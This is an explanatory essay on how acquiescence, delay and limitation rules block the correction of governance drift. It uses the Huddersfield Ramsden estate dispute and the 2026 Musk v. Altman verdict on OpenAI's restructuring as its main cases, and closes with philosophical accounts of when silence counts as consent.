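# Acquiescence and Delay as Obstacles to Correcting AI Governance Failures

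## What acquiescence, delay and drift mean

A person acquiesces when they know their rights and what the other side is doing, but say nothing in circumstances where silence reasonably signals acceptance. Courts have long refused to help people who acquiesced and complained afterwards. Similarly, people who fund, found or oversee an artificial intelligence project may watch it depart from its stated purpose, let the early steps pass, and later find that they have waited too long to challenge it. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from property disputes, much of it from a dispute over building plots in nineteenth-century Yorkshire.

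### The landowner who says nothing

In the textbook example, someone starts to build a house on land they mistakenly believe is theirs. The neighbour who owns the land sees the mistake, keeps quiet until the house is up, and then claims both land and house. Lord Cranworth, the Lord Chancellor, said in *Ramsden v Dyson* (1866), a judgment of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that a court of equity would stop the owner. Courts of equity could restrain people from insisting on their strict legal rights where that would be unjust. He attached two conditions, which the Bombay High Court later quoted in *Ranchhodlal Vandravandas Patvari vs The Secretary Of State For India* (1910). The builder must believe that they own the land, and the real owner must know at the time that the builder is mistaken. Someone who knowingly builds on another person's land gets no protection, and the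 owner may keep the building.

Cranworth was deciding a different dispute, which the landowner, Sir John William Ramsden, won. Ramsden owned the land on which Huddersfield stood. The Spectator reported in May 1864 that 1,700 of the townspeople had built there without leases because they thought the late Sir John Ramsden's word was as good as a written one. Halstead's *The Ramsden Estate Dispute of 1850-1867* traces the habit to lax management. The estate's agent visited twice a year, people sometimes put up buildings without telling anyone, and the rent without a lease was half the rent with one. Joseph Thornton, a young partner in a cloth-dressing firm, spent about £1,850 on a house and its grounds in the late 1830s. Ramsden's resident agent told him that taking a lease would be foolish because he would be just as safe without one. In November 1861 the estate served seven notices to quit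 on the leaders of an association its tenants had formed to defend their position.

Thornton sued for a lease and won in 1864, but lost two years later in the House of Lords, in what is now the leading authority on the legal consequences of keeping silent. The majority held that he had proved neither that he believed he had an absolute right to a lease nor that Ramsden knew of any such belief. The assurances meant only that tenants could rely on the Ramsden family's honour, and in Cranworth's view no court can enforce a promise that rests expressly on honour. Lord Kingsdown dissented. He thought it was enough that a landlord had created or encouraged an expectation of a definite interest in the land, and had then let the tenant spend money in reliance on it without objecting. Lord Walker reviewed the case in the House of Lords' 2008 decision in *Cobbe v. Yeoman's Row Management Ltd*. He thought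 the judges had really disagreed about what the agent had said, which was a question of fact, and he noted that later courts have often preferred Kingsdown's statement of the law.

### Acquiescence and the rules around it

Judges have since loosened Cranworth's conditions. Nearly Legal (2010), a housing-law site, quotes Lord Justice Patten on the "flexible and very fact-specific approach" that a court may now take to acquiescence. The boundaries of acquiescence are also unclear, because several other rules have much the same effect.

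The nearest concept is estoppel, which stops someone from going back on words or conduct on which another person has reasonably relied. Kingsdown's landlord is an example. Estoppel depends mainly on what the other person did in response, and silence is only one of the things that can give rise to it. Its effect can be permanent. According to an Estates Gazette case report, a court may grant the person who relied a lasting right over the land, which also binds later owners. Waiver means knowingly giving up a right. It can happen quickly, as when an investor signs a letter renouncing a veto, and in general it does not require anyone to have lost anything as a result.

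Laches is a defence that bars a claim because unreasonable delay has harmed the other side. No fixed period triggers it, and even a very long delay may not be enough. Matthew Fisher, the organist of the band Procol Harum, composed the organ solo of "A Whiter Shade of Pale" in 1967 and sued for a share of the musical copyright in 2005. English law set no limitation period for such a claim, so his opponents relied on laches and estoppel. They lost, and Fisher kept a 40 per cent share. In the House of Lords' *Fisher v Brooker & Ors* (2009), Lord Neuberger explained that laches can bar only equitable relief, meaning discretionary remedies such as injunctions. A declaration that Fisher owned part of the copyright was not equitable relief. His opponents also could not show that the delay had harmed them, because they had benefited from his share for almost forty years without paying him. Lord Neuberger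 also doubted whether, in a case like this one, acquiescence added anything to estoppel and laches. The US Supreme Court held in 2014 that laches cannot defeat a claim for copyright damages if the owner sues within the three years that the statute allows.

A limitation period replaces this weighing of delay against harm with a fixed time limit set by a legislature. Once it expires, the claimant can no longer bring the claim, however little harm the delay has caused. The period normally starts at accrual, when the claim comes into being, but it can also start at inquiry notice, when someone knows enough that a reasonable person would investigate. It can also be paused (tolled), for instance by agreement or while a wrongdoer conceals the wrong.

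The Bombay case shows that this is separate from acquiescence. Some householders had built over a strip of government land about 68 feet long and 2 feet wide, and the government seems to have overlooked it for thirteen years. The householders' plea of acquiescence failed because their own title deed named the government as the owner, so they could hardly claim to have made a mistake. The limitation rule did not help them either, because it gave the government sixty years to sue.

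A statute of repose is harsher than an ordinary limitation period because it sets a final deadline that runs from the act itself, whatever anyone knew. Lawyers use "repose" to mean freedom from further challenge. Under a ten-year statute of repose for building defects, for example, an owner whose wall cracks in year eleven has no claim, even if nobody could have found the fault sooner.

| Rule | Knowledge | Elapsed time | Harm to the other side | What it bars |
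|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Of one's own rights and the other side's conduct | No fixed period | Usually, such as money spent in reliance | Objecting to what one appeared to accept |
| Waiver | Of the right given up | None | Generally not necessary | Enforcing that right |
| Estoppel | Not always necessary | None | Yes, through reasonable reliance | Going back on one's words or conduct |
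| Laches | Usually, or the means of finding out | Unreasonable delay | Usually | Equitable remedies such as injunctions |
| Limitation period | Sometimes relevant to when the clock starts | Fixed by statute | Irrelevant | Bringing the claim |
| Statute of repose | Irrelevant | Fixed, from the act itself | Irrelevant | Bringing the claim, even for a hidden wrong |

### Drift, and who is there to see it

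These rules are easiest to apply to a single visible event, such as someone building a house. They are harder to apply to drift, a gradual departure from a project's stated purpose or rules in steps that each look small.

Huddersfield had something like it. From about 1845 anyone applying for a plot without a lease had to sign a paper accepting the status of tenant-at-will, which meant the landlord could remove them when he chose. For sixty years the estate had charged a flat fee of half a crown when a tenancy changed hands. In April 1850 George Loch, who managed the estate, began adding a little to the yearly rent at each transfer. He assured the tenants that the addition was nominal, perhaps a penny in the pound. Joshua Hobson, a local journalist, answered that the amount hardly mattered, because a tenant who accepted any increase would have to accept every later one and would be open to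 eviction without full compensation for the building. Loch's assurances still quietened the matter, and Hobson later called the charge "the thin edge of the wedge". In 1853 the estate decided to stop creating these tenancies, and in 1858 it decided to stop transferring the existing ones. The seven notices to the association's leaders came three years later.

Loch had his own reason to hurry. Halstead recounts that by 1850 he feared the tenants might win a claim in equity because the estate had tolerated the old custom for so long. Each side's silence could therefore be used against it. The two sides also disagreed about what the original arrangement had been, so they could not agree on whether anyone had drifted from it.

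An AI project can present the same difficulty. Suppose a non-profit laboratory promises to publish its models. It delays one release for a safety check, gives the next only to approved researchers, and two years later sells access to a model whose workings it keeps secret. A donor who thought the first delay sensible has not obviously accepted the sale, but it is hard to say when the donor should have objected. The donor is an early stakeholder, meaning a founder, donor, investor, employee, board member or regulator who is involved in a project before its later direction is settled. Early stakeholders often hold a weaker position than Ramsden, who owned the land. Someone who gives money to a charitable trust (property that its trustees must use for a specific charitable purpose) no longer owns the money and may have no right to sue over its use.

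An organisation can reduce the guesswork by deciding beforehand what silence will mean. An objection window is a stated period in which named people may challenge a decision, with a stated effect if nobody does. If the estate had given its tenants six months to contest the charge of 1850, and told them in writing what acceptance would do to their tenure, there would have been much less to argue about in 1864. A standstill bars anyone from carrying out the decision while the window is open. Neither device helps much if the people entitled to object are afraid to, or see no reason to until later. A review point is meant for those cases. It is a date or event at which the organisation must re-examine a decision, whether or not anyone has objected. Under a sunset clause, a permission or rule expires unless those who want it to continue actively renew it.

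### How past silence blocks correction

Someone who kept quiet and now wants a change reversed may meet any of three obstacles.

The law may have taken away the right to act. When Loch first inspected the Huddersfield estate in 1844, he learned that some occupiers had paid no ground rent for so many years that they could claim the freehold, or outright ownership. The Ramsdens had failed to collect the rent, but they had not agreed to give the plots away.

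Even when the right to sue survives, the other side can cite silence as evidence of agreement. Thornton brought his case in time, but when he mortgaged the house in 1858, he and the lender's representative had signed forms that described it as held at will. Neither man read them, and nobody explained what the words meant. The majority in the House of Lords held that tenants who dealt with the estate using such papers must have understood the term in its legal sense. Unlike an expired limitation period, such evidence is open to argument. Kingsdown thought his colleagues had made too much of the phrase, which in Huddersfield had a local meaning much closer to secure tenure. In Fisher's case, Lord Neuberger accepted that the organist's failure to mention the copyright when he left the band in 1969 could in principle have cast doubt on the value of his contribution, but it made no difference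 on the facts the trial judge had found.

The remaining obstacle is what lawyers call reliance, which means that people make investments and commitments on the assumption that a decision will stand. Reliance can make a decision too expensive or damaging to reverse, even for someone with every legal right to reverse it. The estate's first successful eviction, in 1858, alarmed a bank that had lent £600 to a tenant named John Redfearn, with his buildings as security. The bank pressed for repayment, and Redfearn had to sell his stock and machinery. Another tenant took down his building and rebuilt it on a different estate, which few householders could probably have done. Even Ramsden, who won outright in 1866, was asking Parliament within months for power to grant 999-year leases, which the tenants' association welcomed as a boon. He wrote of the "bitter memories" that the litigation would otherwise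 leave behind, so he seems to have been motivated at least partly by concern about losing goodwill.

These obstacles can occur separately. Ramsden kept his legal right but found it unwise to use it in full, while the estate lost the unpaid plots without any sign that it had consented. Fisher could also keep his right but lose a remedy, since the House of Lords confirmed his ownership but allowed that a court might one day refuse him an injunction if his delay had made it oppressive to others.

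A time bar does not decide whether the conduct was right. If the government in the Bombay case had waited sixty-one years, the householders would presumably have kept their strip, but the encroachment would have been the same act it was in year thirteen. Lord Neuberger thought that Fisher would have faced considerable difficulties in Scotland, where a right that nobody exercises for twenty years can lapse (Lord Hope was inclined to think that the Scottish rule does not cover copyright). Fisher's part in writing the song would have been the same there. Cranworth ruled against the tenants but declined to say whether they might fairly expect more from the Ramsden family than the law gave them. The 2026 verdict in *Musk v. Altman* went against Elon Musk, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, because he had sued too late, and no court has decided whether OpenAI's alleged departure from its founding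 purpose was a wrong.

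## Musk v. Altman, a founder's challenge rejected as too late

Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a California federal court on 5 August 2024. He alleged that they had turned a charity he had helped found and fund into a business, and he later added Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, as a defendant. The fullest account of the facts is in FindLaw's *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*, the text of an order that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers issued on 15 January 2026. To decide whether the case needed a trial, she began with the undisputed facts, though the two sides disagreed a good deal about what those facts meant.

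### How OpenAI changed between 2015 and 2023

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its official purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The founders thought "someone other than Google" should build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. They agreed that the technology should benefit the public, that OpenAI would "seek to open source" it (publish it for anyone to use), and that the organisation would not exist for anyone's private gain.

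Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and another $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. The money first went through YC.org, a charity that took in donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status. Later it went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, accounts whose provider owns the money and normally follows the donor's advice about where to send it.

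By 2017 the founders had begun to doubt that donations would be enough. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate. On 20 September 2017 Musk lost patience with the talks and emailed the others, telling them to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He would pay nothing more until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for a start-up. His own suggestion, which OpenAI's lawyers date to February 2018, was that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow".

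Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who also worked for Musk. In November, Brockman and Sutskever brought Musk ideas for raising more charitable money. As late as January 2018, Brockman told him that OpenAI would try its best to remain a non-profit.

In private, Brockman was less sure. In September 2017 he wrote in his personal notes, which Musk's side calls a diary, that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He also asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. After a meeting on 6 November, he recorded the conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company with a social purpose. He did not want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".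 He added that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

Gonzalez Rogers thought a reader could take these notes as a sign that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. They could also be the notes of someone who had not made up his mind. Musk saw them only because Brockman had to hand them over during the lawsuit. In 2017, Musk had to rely on the assurances and his own suspicions.

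Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 but agreed to keep donating and advising. A few weeks later, Altman told Microsoft about a plan for a commercial venture to sell hardware and services for training AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had paid for open research so that others could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

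At least one big donor, Musk, received some of the plans. On 31 August 2018 Altman sent him a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, a new for-profit subsidiary. On 6 March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement, which described a "capped-profit" company whose investors understood that they should never expect a profit. Musk did not respond to either. OpenAI published the announcement on 11 March, and after the press reported it, Musk asked Altman to be "explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm".

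That message makes it very hard to argue that Musk had not heard of the for-profit arm. He may still have known little about how it worked. The cap on profits was "north of $250 billion", and the non-profit would share in the remaining returns only after investors had reached the cap. OpenAI also moved all its employees, and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the non-profit had developed, into the new company. Gonzalez Rogers saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

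In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI for a stake entitling it to up to $20 billion in profits. It also got the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model openly. In September 2020 journalists reported that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Musk said publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last payment, for the office rent, on 14 September that year. In October Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something", and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said they needed to think through how Musk saw a closed OpenAI.

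Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, with a right to receive up to $12 billion. In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a restructuring plan that aimed, in part, to remove the non-profit from formal control. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to put $10 billion into a replacement company called OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft could receive up to $60 billion, a ceiling that would rise by 20 per cent a year from January 2025, doubling in under four years. Musk's lawyers described the 2023 deal as the one that removed the profit caps, but the terms set out in FindLaw's text kept a ceiling, though it would matter less each year as it rose.

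### Why the judge sent the timing question to trial

OpenAI had asked Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, which would end the case without a trial. A judge may grant it only if there is no real dispute about any fact that matters. She also had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk.

OpenAI first argued that Musk had no right to sue because he was only a donor and had given through intermediaries. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, holding that in California the person who creates a charitable trust may go to court to enforce it, and that Musk had not lost that right by using a donor-advised fund. She did not decide whether a trust existed. A gift can create one if it is made for a specific purpose rather than for an organisation's general purposes, and the parties disagreed about whether Musk had given on the condition that OpenAI stay open source and non-profit.

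The timing dispute mainly concerned Musk's fraud claim, which California law gives a claimant three years to file. The period starts when the claimant discovers the facts or has enough notice that he should have discovered them. Musk filed in August 2024, so his claim would be too late if he had reached that point before August 2021.

OpenAI proposed two moments when Musk had the relevant knowledge. One was in 2017, because Musk had testified before trial that he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" that year. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not think this settled the matter, because Altman and Brockman had repeatedly reassured him after he voiced his doubts, and he had kept giving OpenAI millions of dollars. A suspicion is weaker evidence of knowledge if the other side then talks the person out of it.

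OpenAI's other date was 2019, for which it had stronger documents. Musk had the term sheet and the draft announcement, and Microsoft had made its investment public. He replied that OpenAI had changed "gradually, and by a matter of degrees", and that its "bare bones" disclosures hid how high the profit cap was and how much had left the non-profit. He therefore could not, he argued, have discovered the true extent of the alleged fraud until 2023. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that she could not decide between the two competing narratives herself.

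She took the same approach to unjust enrichment, a claim that someone has unfairly kept a benefit at another person's expense. The time limit for that claim was two years. Musk had made his last payment almost four years before he sued, but he said he had no reason to know of the claim until the $10 billion deal of 2023. If that was true, he had sued in time.

OpenAI's gradual change therefore helped Musk at this stage. If OpenAI had become a for-profit company in a single public step in 2019, he would have found it much harder to explain why he didn't understand what had happened until 2023.

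### The claims that went to trial

Four claims against OpenAI and its founders survived the January order: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud, and constructive fraud, which depends on a relationship of trust. A claim against Microsoft for aiding and abetting a breach of duty also survived, but Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's two other claims against the company.

The fraud claims never reached the jury. Musk agreed in April to drop both of them (MLex, *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case*, 2026), and the judge approved this on the Friday before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). The remaining questions were whether OpenAI had misused charitable money and whether the defendants had unfairly kept the benefit of it. Musk no longer had to prove an intention to deceive, for which Brockman's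 notes were the most direct evidence, but his lawyer still questioned Brockman about the phrase "morally bankrupt" on the witness stand.

Gonzalez Rogers had decided in March that jurors would consider "whether Musk filed his case within each claim's limitation period", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman Mar 16 2026* (2026). In the same order, she declined to split the trial. Shortly before it began, she changed her mind and divided it into liability and remedies phases, with jurors serving only as advisers, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reports. The loss of the fraud claims may explain the change, because American courts have traditionally left trust claims to a judge, and plaintiffs usually have no right to a jury on them.

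The verdict form had eight questions, beginning with those about timing. Before deliberations, MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted that these "could short-circuit the rest of the jury's work". The website devtake gives the exact cut-off dates.

| Claim | Defendants | Limitation period | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
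| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting breach of duty | Microsoft | Apparently three years | 14 November 2021 |

If Musk knew or should have known of a claim before its cut-off date, he had sued too late. The first two dates are counted back from the filing of the federal case. (devtake mistakenly gives the filing date as February 2024, when Musk sued in a California state court, but the cut-offs do not fit that date.) Microsoft's date differs, presumably because Musk added the company to the case in November 2024.

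An earlier filing would probably have made little difference. If the three years had been counted back from February 2024, the first cut-off would have been February 2021, five months after Musk called OpenAI "captured".

### What each side told the jury

The trial opened on 28 April 2026, and the evidence and closing arguments took almost three weeks. Musk testified first. According to Snappr News' *Musk v. Altman*, he described realising in three phases, the last beginning around 2022, that OpenAI's leaders were making money from it. His lawyers argued that the breach was not complete until the 2023 investment, or at least that he did not know of it until then.

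This account was probably an honest description of how people come to distrust a former partner, but it was risky because either of the two phases before Musk became certain could have amounted to inquiry notice. For the trust claim to survive, jurors had to believe that nothing he had learned by August 2021 should have made him look further. The unjust enrichment claim might have been too late even when counted from the third phase, if that phase began in the first half of 2022.

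OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, argued that Musk quit, predicted the company would fail, and sued once it had succeeded without him. In about four hours of testimony, Altman said that he had never promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit, and that Musk had walked away when its funding looked uncertain: "We were kind of left for dead." Altman's September 2017 email is consistent with his denial in a narrow sense, since it expressed enthusiasm for the non-profit structure without promising to keep it. But Musk had asked for a firm commitment and might well have thought he was getting one.

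Altman and Brockman also testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to fold it into Tesla. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk testified that he left after the others decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. If he was negotiating over shares in a for-profit company before he left, the company OpenAI announced in 2019 can hardly have surprised him. He could still object to its form, since supporting one kind of for-profit arm does not commit a founder to accepting every kind.

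The defendants stressed that Musk sued only after he had started xAI, a competing AI company. Rivalry does not affect a limitation period, but it could affect how far jurors believed Musk's explanation for the delay. Two days before the trial, Musk contacted OpenAI's founders to suggest a settlement. When Brockman turned him down, The Ringer (2026) reports, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. Jurors should not have heard about this exchange, because the pretrial order excluded settlement talks from evidence.

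Microsoft's defence also relied partly on Musk's silence. Nadella testified that Musk had never told him the investments broke any commitment. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, argued in closing that the quarrel between Musk and Altman essentially did not concern the company.

In closing arguments reported in Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked the jury to judge Altman's honesty and said the defendants could not win if jurors could not trust him. Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, answered that no document and no other witness backed up Musk's account. Her point was probably stronger on timing. Jurors who distrusted Altman completely could still conclude from his emails to Musk, and from Musk's public writing, that Musk had reason to act before August 2021.

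### The verdict and the judge's decision

The nine jurors began deliberating on Monday 18 May 2026 and agreed unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. They reached the same conclusion about the claim against Microsoft. They answered only the questions about limitation periods, so weeks of testimony about OpenAI's early days and its board's attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 had little to do with the result.

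The jury was advisory, so its answer did not bind Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted it as her own decision the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Michigan Public (2026) also reported that she agreed and dismissed the case. She said from the bench that there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and, according to devtake, that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

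She had refused to do that four months earlier, in January. The two decisions are consistent, because at that stage she had to resolve every reasonable doubt about the evidence in Musk's favor. Once the witnesses had testified, she could weigh what they said, and she evidently did not find his explanation convincing.

A federal judge who uses an advisory jury must make findings of fact and state the legal conclusions, either aloud in court or in a written opinion. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that Gonzalez Rogers would rule in writing. It is unclear whether she has. An appeals court would review her findings, not the jury's.

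Both sides claimed more than the verdict established. Savitt told reporters that the decision was substantive and that Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late. They did not say why he had waited, and they made no finding that OpenAI is a "mission-driven organization", as Savitt also said. Musk, in a post quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026), called the result a "calendar technicality". He wrote that Altman and Brockman had without doubt enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!", though no judge or jury has found that they did.

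### What remains undecided

The verdict form has answers only to the limitation questions (The Decoder, 2026). Nobody has therefore decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, and the January order shows that this was far from settled. Nor has anyone decided whether OpenAI broke the terms of any such trust by building a for-profit company, whether Altman, Brockman or OpenAI kept anything they should not have, or whether Microsoft knowingly helped anyone breach a duty.

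OpenAI also raised the defence of unclean hands, which can defeat a claim by someone who behaved badly in the same affair. OpenAI cited Musk's attempts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. The jury did not reach this defence. There was no ruling on laches either, so nobody has decided whether the delay harmed OpenAI or Microsoft.

The jury also did not find that Musk had consented. OpenAI used his failure to answer the emails of August 2018 and March 2019 as evidence that he had learned of the plan, and did not need to prove that he approved of it. Musk could have replied to each email with a refusal and still have lost, because a refusal would have shown even more clearly that he knew. When he publicly objected in his comment of September 2020, it stopped nothing and became evidence of how early he had understood what was happening. An early stakeholder who complains about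 a change does not necessarily preserve the right to challenge it.

The courts did not stop OpenAI from restructuring while the dispute went on. In November 2024 Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to block the company's conversion until the case was over. At a hearing in February 2025, she called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch. By the time the jury sat, OpenAI had completed a restructuring that involved the attorneys general of two states.

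### What Musk asked for, and where the figures come from

Press reports differ on how much Musk sought in damages. The best-documented range is $79 billion to $134 billion, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) traces to a court filing of 16 January 2026, the day after the judge's order. The filing relied on calculations by C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist whom Musk had hired as an expert witness. Many later headlines gave only the top of that range, $134 billion. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives a higher figure, whose origin is unclear.

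Even the lower figure is about two thousand times what Musk gave, because Wazzan was estimating how much of OpenAI's present value came from Musk's contributions rather than adding up the donations. He was the first witness in the remedies phase, which began without the jury while it deliberated. He had testified for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict. Gonzalez Rogers did not seem persuaded by the damages evidence, and devtake quotes her telling one of Musk's experts that his analysis seemed "devoid of connection to the underlying facts".

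Musk changed his request in April, telling the court that he would seek no award for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled and would prefer any money to go to the OpenAI charity. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board. OpenAI objected that the change came just weeks before trial. It accused him of "injecting chaos into the proceedings" in a filing covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026).

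Sending the money to the charity made Musk's case more coherent, since someone who says charitable property was diverted would normally want the charity to get it back. But the rest of the remedy was no easier to grant. *'Constantly Shifting'* (Atkins, 2026) reported on 17 April that Gonzalez Rogers doubted she had the authority to order what he wanted. Winning on timeliness, or even on the merits, might therefore not have undone the change. By 2026 the company had taken in more than $13 billion from Microsoft alone, and Musk's lawyers valued the business at $800 billion.

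### The appeal and the claims that remain

Musk announced on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that his lawyers were already preparing the appeal. Molo told the Daily Journal that the evidence of a breach was "quite strong in our favor", but Musk would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late before he could get a hearing on that evidence. No ruling on an appeal has been reported, and it is unclear whether Musk has formally filed an appeal.

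Musk would find an appeal difficult because appeal judges normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and what he knew by August 2021 is largely a question of fact. He would have a better chance if he could show that Gonzalez Rogers had applied the wrong legal rule, for example about when the time limit for suing starts to run on a breach that happens in stages. Federal courts also usually make a losing party wait for a final judgment on the whole case before appealing, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on the part already decided.

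Parts of the case are still open. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers postponed Musk's antitrust claims, which concern competition between AI companies, to hold an early trial on the charity claims. She also left OpenAI's claims against Musk for the second phase. On 1 July 2026 MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment". Nine days later Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, described a new order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims. They were unsure how far those claims would get, partly because Gonzalez Rogers had been sceptical of them. After the charity trial, she had remarked that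 "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

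## When silence counts as agreement

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* never had to decide whether Musk had agreed to OpenAI's new structure by not answering two emails about it. When philosophers consider whether silence counts as agreement, they tend to ask whether the silent person has given someone else permission, while judges more often ask whether it would be fair to let that person object now.

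### Simmons's conditions

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. The political philosopher A. John Simmons thought this stretched the word "consent" too far. He set a demanding standard in "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation", a 1976 article that he later revised for his book *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). In the book, he defines consenting as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act, and says you have to do it intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily.

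His example is a company board meeting. Chairman Jones announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, that attendance is mandatory, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. Simmons thinks the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye". Jones now has a right to move the meeting, which he does not normally have, and they have an obligation to turn up. Their silence has this effect only because five conditions hold:

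1. They know that Jones is asking for their consent. This excludes anyone who was asleep, did not hear him, or did not realise that he was asking for anything.
2. They have a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it. This excludes people who disagree but do not know the procedure.
3. They know when the period ends. This excludes people who are still making up their minds because they think they have time.
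4. Objecting is reasonably easy. Jones cannot insist that objectors perform a back handspring.
5. Objecting does not cost too much. If Jones has objectors dismissed and imprisoned, the silence of the rest tells him nothing about what they accept.

For Simmons, silence can count as consent even when dissenting would be uncomfortable. A member who is nervous about speaking to Jones, or worries that Jones will not offer him a lift to the station afterwards, still consents by keeping quiet. But silence is not consent if the member could dissent only by resigning and giving up company benefits. Simmons admits that some people would say a member in this second position does consent, but that the consent does not bind. He thinks the choice of description matters little, since the member owes nothing either way.

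The condition about the consequences of objecting draws heavily on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who argued against the idea that poor peasants accept their government by not emigrating. Hume compared the peasant to a man whom others carried aboard a ship while he slept, without asking him before it sailed. The man can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the ocean and drowning, so staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts it.

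Joseph Tussman, a later defender of consent theory, replied that an unpleasant alternative can still leave someone with a real choice. Simmons takes this seriously. A state could formally ask each citizen to stay or go by a certain date and help the poor leave, which would meet most of his conditions. He still doubts that staying would amount to consent, because people cannot take their home, family and friends with them. A founder who can object to a project's new direction only by leaving is in a similar but much milder position.

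Simmons also separates consent from approval. A board member who hates the new meeting time but says nothing has consented to it, while one who would have welcomed it but was out of the room has not. So an early stakeholder's enthusiasm for a project's first steps is poor evidence of consent to its later ones.

### Silence in ordinary conversation

Sanford Goldberg argues in *Conversational Pressure* (2020) that silence can signal assent even when nobody has formally called for objections, as is usually the case. Klieber's reconstruction of his argument in *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (2024) starts from the idea that conversation is a cooperative activity. Someone who rejects what they hear but says nothing may mislead the others about what they think, and perhaps about the facts. They therefore have a reason to speak up, and the others may presume that a listener who stays quiet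 has not rejected what they heard. If Charly says that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen", and Burcu knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody", Charly is entitled to expect a correction. Goldberg also points to proverbs in ten languages to the effect that silence means assent, and to organisations that adopt a proposal if nobody objects.

This is only a default. It doesn't apply when the exchange is not really a cooperative conversation, or when something else explains the silence better. For example, the listener may be part of a large crowd, may think the subject too trivial to argue about, or may face serious consequences for disagreeing.

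Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, thinks Goldberg's exceptions are too common to count as exceptions. People keep quiet to save their objections for occasions when others will listen, or because the speaker has power over them. Some are shy or come from cultures that discourage open disagreement, and many are just tired or busy. Silence also has several conventional meanings, even within a single culture. Lackey quotes Takie Sugiyama Lebra's observation that in Japanese group decisions it can be taken as polite acquiescence or as disagreement. Listeners usually cannot tell why someone is silent, so Lackey doubts they can infer much from silence in general.

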